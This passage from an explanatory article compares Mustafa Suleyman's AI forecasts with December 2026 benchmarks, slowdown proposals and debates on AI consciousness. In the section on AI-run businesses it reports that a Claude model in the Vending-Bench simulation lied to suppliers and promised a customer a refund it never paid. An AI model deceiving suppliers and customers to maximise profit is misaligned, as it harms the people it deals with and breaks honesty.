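3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, beginning with agreements that suit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

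Amodei was therefore asking for less than the signatories of the 2023 letter, who wanted training above a certain level to stop altogether. Ingham (2026) reported in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. Such an agreement faced familiar practical obstacles. Nobody had settled how to monitor the parties, and AI executives had suggested that they would need the government's consent to avoid breaking American antitrust law. President Trump dismissed those concerns and called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated.

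"Now's the time for coordination," Suleyman told Herrera two days after Amodei's essay, by which he meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He thought people were genuinely concerned about the pace of progress. But he would not say whether Microsoft was involved in any coming safety pact, and he rejected an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity as "not really a helpful frame". He pointed out that companies had floated the idea of embedded evaluators for years. Someone still had to find a neutral third party, decide what the evaluators would do, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators.

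Suleyman's call for disclosure was not an endorsement of a slowdown, since a company could disclose everything about its models and still improve them as fast as it liked. Disclosure would still help anyone who wanted a slowdown, because an agreement to limit capabilities cannot be enforced if outsiders do not know what those capabilities are. Amodei's plan therefore also needed disclosure, but Suleyman asked for it without accepting Amodei's reason for wanting it.

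Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which Suleyman released that day, is mostly about how models should behave. Herrera describes a clear chain of command and a set of constraints on the models. THE Journal, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), reported that a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. If the code works, it will make a misbehaving Microsoft model easier to stop, but it does not commit Microsoft to stop developing new models.

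Holmes wrote in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* that Anthropic's appeal had drawn similar calls from the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. This is weak evidence about Suleyman, since Microsoft has other leaders and Holmes goes on to introduce a separate warning from him. Suleyman openly criticized Anthropic that week. The title of Patel's podcast interview *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, published on 17 September, continues with the charge that Anthropic "is making it worse".

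### "We should stop entirely"

Suleyman went further on 30 November 2026, in an interview with Ina Fried of Axios. "If we can't align it, we should not build it," he said. He said it was "very straightforward that we should stop entirely" in that case, because the goal was to improve human wellbeing. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) adds that he wanted more work to make a measured pace of innovation possible. That is the closest he came to supporting a slowdown, but the wording is the newspaper's, and he gave no rate or limit.

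At Bletchley Park he had promised only to think about a pause, and had given a rough date. Now he said what companies should do and replaced the date with a condition. He was also talking about building AI, not just releasing it. The halt might last much longer than a pause, since it would presumably continue until somebody found a way to align the system. In effect, he was saying what should happen if alignment failed, which his idea of humanist superintelligence had left out.

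Amodei's position was nearly the opposite. According to International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026), he considered stopping or pausing AI "infeasible" but still wanted to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". His proposal would affect every leading company immediately, even if its models were behaving well. Suleyman's rule could be far more drastic, but it would not restrict a company that believes it can align what it is building.

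Whether a company would have to pause therefore depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. International Business Times paraphrases Suleyman as saying that companies should stop building models "they aren't sure they can control". This would put the burden on the developer, and it might already apply to some of the unreleased models that, as The News International mentions, people consider too dangerous to deploy. Suleyman's own words were "if we can't align it", which a company could take to mean that it may continue until someone shows that alignment is impossible. In the remarks the two outlets quote, he did not say which he meant, or whether Microsoft would stop if its competitors kept going.

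## How the Davos forecasts compare with AI in December 2026

Suleyman expected hallucinations to have largely disappeared by January 2027, the earliest of his Davos deadlines. His forecasts about AI-run businesses and digital people have up to two more years to run, and his forecast about jobs has decades.

### Hallucinations

Suleyman named no benchmark for his forecast of 99% to 99.9% accuracy. A good test is AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs the test and lets a model decline to answer.

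Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or an admission that it does not know. A model with 90% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate would be wrong on 5% of all questions.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm also publishes a net score, roughly the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Readers can use both figures to estimate how often each model was wrong.

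| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right when it answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |

Argon comes closest to Suleyman's figure, but only by leaving half the questions without a full answer. Suleyman described this alternative at the town hall, a model that can tell when it does not know. The models with the most knowledge also guess more often than the others.

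Accuracy has improved quickly since Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), when the best models got 39% right. Guessing has declined less steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI had cut the hallucination rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

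Suleyman must have had much easier questions in mind than those in AA-Omniscience. He put the models of January 2024 at 80% or more, and no model scored even half that on AA-Omniscience nearly two years later. The best models may now score 99% on some everyday set of questions, so his number is untestable. But he was wrong that hallucinations would be largely eliminated, since leading models still guess on about half of the hard questions they cannot answer correctly.

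### Long sequences of actions

Suleyman was more successful in predicting that models would move from answering single questions to carrying out whole projects. He gave no date, saying only that it would take two more generations of models, the same two he expected to fix hallucinations.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with what it calls a time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each of many tasks, most of which involve software. They then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time an expert needs. The time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs, since a model may finish in minutes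 a task that takes an expert ten hours.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, they had doubled about every seven months.

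The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in an earlier set and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated that a plausible error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

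Suleyman also expected models to operate a series of services from different companies. On AutomationBench-AA, which simulates business software of this kind, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Gemini 4 Argon achieved 78% of the objectives without breaking the rules. This forecast has therefore come true, but without the factual accuracy that he expected to arrive with it. This is probably because an agent can run the code it writes and try again when the code fails.

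Agents are much less dependable where nothing checks their work automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

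Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, because METR did not measure those horizons directly. But the comparison agrees with Hong's result, and both are reasons not to assume that a company could leave AI unsupervised on a 27-hour job.

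### An AI that runs a business

Suleyman expected that by January 2029 AI would be able to invent, make, market and sell a product at a profit. The published trials have been much smaller than his test of turning $100,000 into $1 million.

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Its assets fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, largely because it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. It also gave discounts to staff who asked for them and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Suleyman had thought in July 2023 that an AI might pass his test by around that time. By the end of 2025 newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing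 money in the shop, though staff could still talk them into bad deals.

Models have done far better in simulation. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, finding suppliers, negotiating and setting prices. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished the second version, which lasts a simulated year, with about $8,000 on average, 16 times its starting balance. It had instructions to make as much money as possible, and it lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid.

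Turning $500 into $8,000 by restocking a machine is a better return than the tenfold one in Suleyman's test. But it is much easier than earning $900,000, because a product that sells a few hundred dollars' worth a week may have no larger market. The simulation also left out the hardest parts of the test, inventing a product and getting a real factory to make it. A real business that lied to its suppliers would soon lose them or face a lawsuit.

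Suleyman also predicted that the capability would be cheap and might even be available in open source. On 7 December 2026 he said that language, code, images and audio were already "trivial, almost zero marginal cost capabilities" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). That is an exaggeration for the most difficult work. In October, Artificial Analysis paid an average of $10.04 per task to run Claude Opus 5.5 on its Intelligence Index, a collection of nine benchmarks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored only three points lower at $1.27 per task. Either price would be small for a profitable business.

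Open-weight models are further behind. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the index in October, while the best models anyone could download scored 32. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but its developer had not yet released the weights. The gap also depends on the kind of work. Kimi led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests complex command-line work, but scored 34% on a benchmark of scientific research, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi's overall gap was 12 points, up from 3 on the previous version of the index. Artificial Analysis changed the benchmarks between versions, so the increase may be due more to the new tests than to open models getting worse.

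Suleyman's forecast is plausibly on track, because agents are improving fast and two years remain. But running a simulated vending machine is not evidence that an AI can launch a product. An open release of equally capable AI by January 2029 looks less likely than a cheap paid service, though Suleyman said only that an open release was possible.

### Digital people

The deadline for Suleyman's forecast of digital people as clever as humans falls between January 2027 and January 2029. Models already hold fluent conversations. Whether they are as clever as people depends on the task, since the models that score highest on tests of research-level physics fall short of Epoch's standard for an employee. The forecast does not say which tasks matter, so this part of it is close to untestable.

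He also predicted that many people would believe these AIs were conscious. The Sentience Institute, which surveys attitudes to AI, had already found in 2023 that about one in five American adults thought some AI was sentient. If a fifth of adults counts as "many", his prediction was already true when he made it. His more interesting prediction was that people would demand rights for AIs or try to stop anyone from switching them off. A survey about beliefs cannot show how many people would act on them.

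Suleyman developed the idea in an August 2025 essay about what he called seemingly conscious AI, which shows all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. He wanted companies to agree that their models are not conscious and to design moments that remind users of this, perhaps under a legal requirement. He thought a model's behaviour could not show that it was conscious.

At Davos, Suleyman had asked people to exclude AIs from society without settling whether they could suffer. In December 2026 he said they could not. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that a being can suffer only if it has a "biologically instantiated pain network", whereas a model "is a matrix multiplication which exists in abstract bit space". He expected machines to "imitate the storytelling of suffering", the argument from training data that he had not made at the town hall. His interviewer, Jeremy Kahn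 of Fortune, mentioned research showing that models can form internal patterns that work somewhat like pain. Suleyman replied that those patterns had no counterpart in biology.

This answer assumes, without proving it, that suffering depends on living tissue. Philosophers disagree about that, and those who think suffering depends on how a system processes information will not be persuaded by hearing that a computer is not alive. Suleyman's definition also means that no discovery about the inside of a model could count against him. He is right that a model's statements about itself are poor evidence, but that applies equally to denials. If a company trains a model to say that it feels nothing, as Suleyman would like, the model's denial is not evidence that it feels nothing.

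His practical argument is stronger. He says a model that first considers its own feelings would be "much, much more difficult" to control, so he objects to Anthropic's work on model welfare, which includes letting some Claude models end abusive conversations in rare cases. A company could accept this argument and avoid building models that claim to have feelings, while admitting that it does not know whether its models have any.

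### Work

Suleyman expected AI mostly to help workers until the 2040s, so until then nobody can test the warning about jobs that he gave CNBC. Even then, if governments have intervened and jobs have survived, he could still have been right about what the market would have done alone.

The early evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, found in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other work. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI tends to automate tasks instead of helping people with them, as one would expect if Suleyman were right. But that autumn the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. Both results can be true, because young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force.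 Neither result shows whether the economy will create enough other work, as Varadkar told the panel at Davos it usually has.

Slow adoption could also hide what AI can do. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Suleyman said at the town hall that some medical models already matched human performance but that nobody deployed them, because people expect more of a machine than of a doctor. If other professions also hold back such models, employment will change long after the technology does.

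His recent forecasts have much shorter timelines. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that within a year or 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks that involve sitting at a computer, including those in accounting, law, marketing and project management. In December he said that models would "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and "certainly by '28". Lichtenberg says this allows slightly more time than the February forecast. The December forecast is also easier to meet, since a model can be better than people at a task that employers still give to people.

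METR's trend gives the December forecast some support. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach about 3,300 hours by the end of 2028, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work. But AI would still succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, and the trend is based mostly on software tasks whose answers a computer can check, which much office work is not like.

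"Human-level" is also a vague term. In January 2024, Suleyman told the Davos town hall that the latest models already had "approximately human-level performance across a wide range of knowledge-based tasks", though by his own estimate they got 15% to 20% of facts wrong. A fairer test for 2028 would be like Hong's, in which an organisation gives a model its ordinary work and decides whether it would accept the result from an employee.
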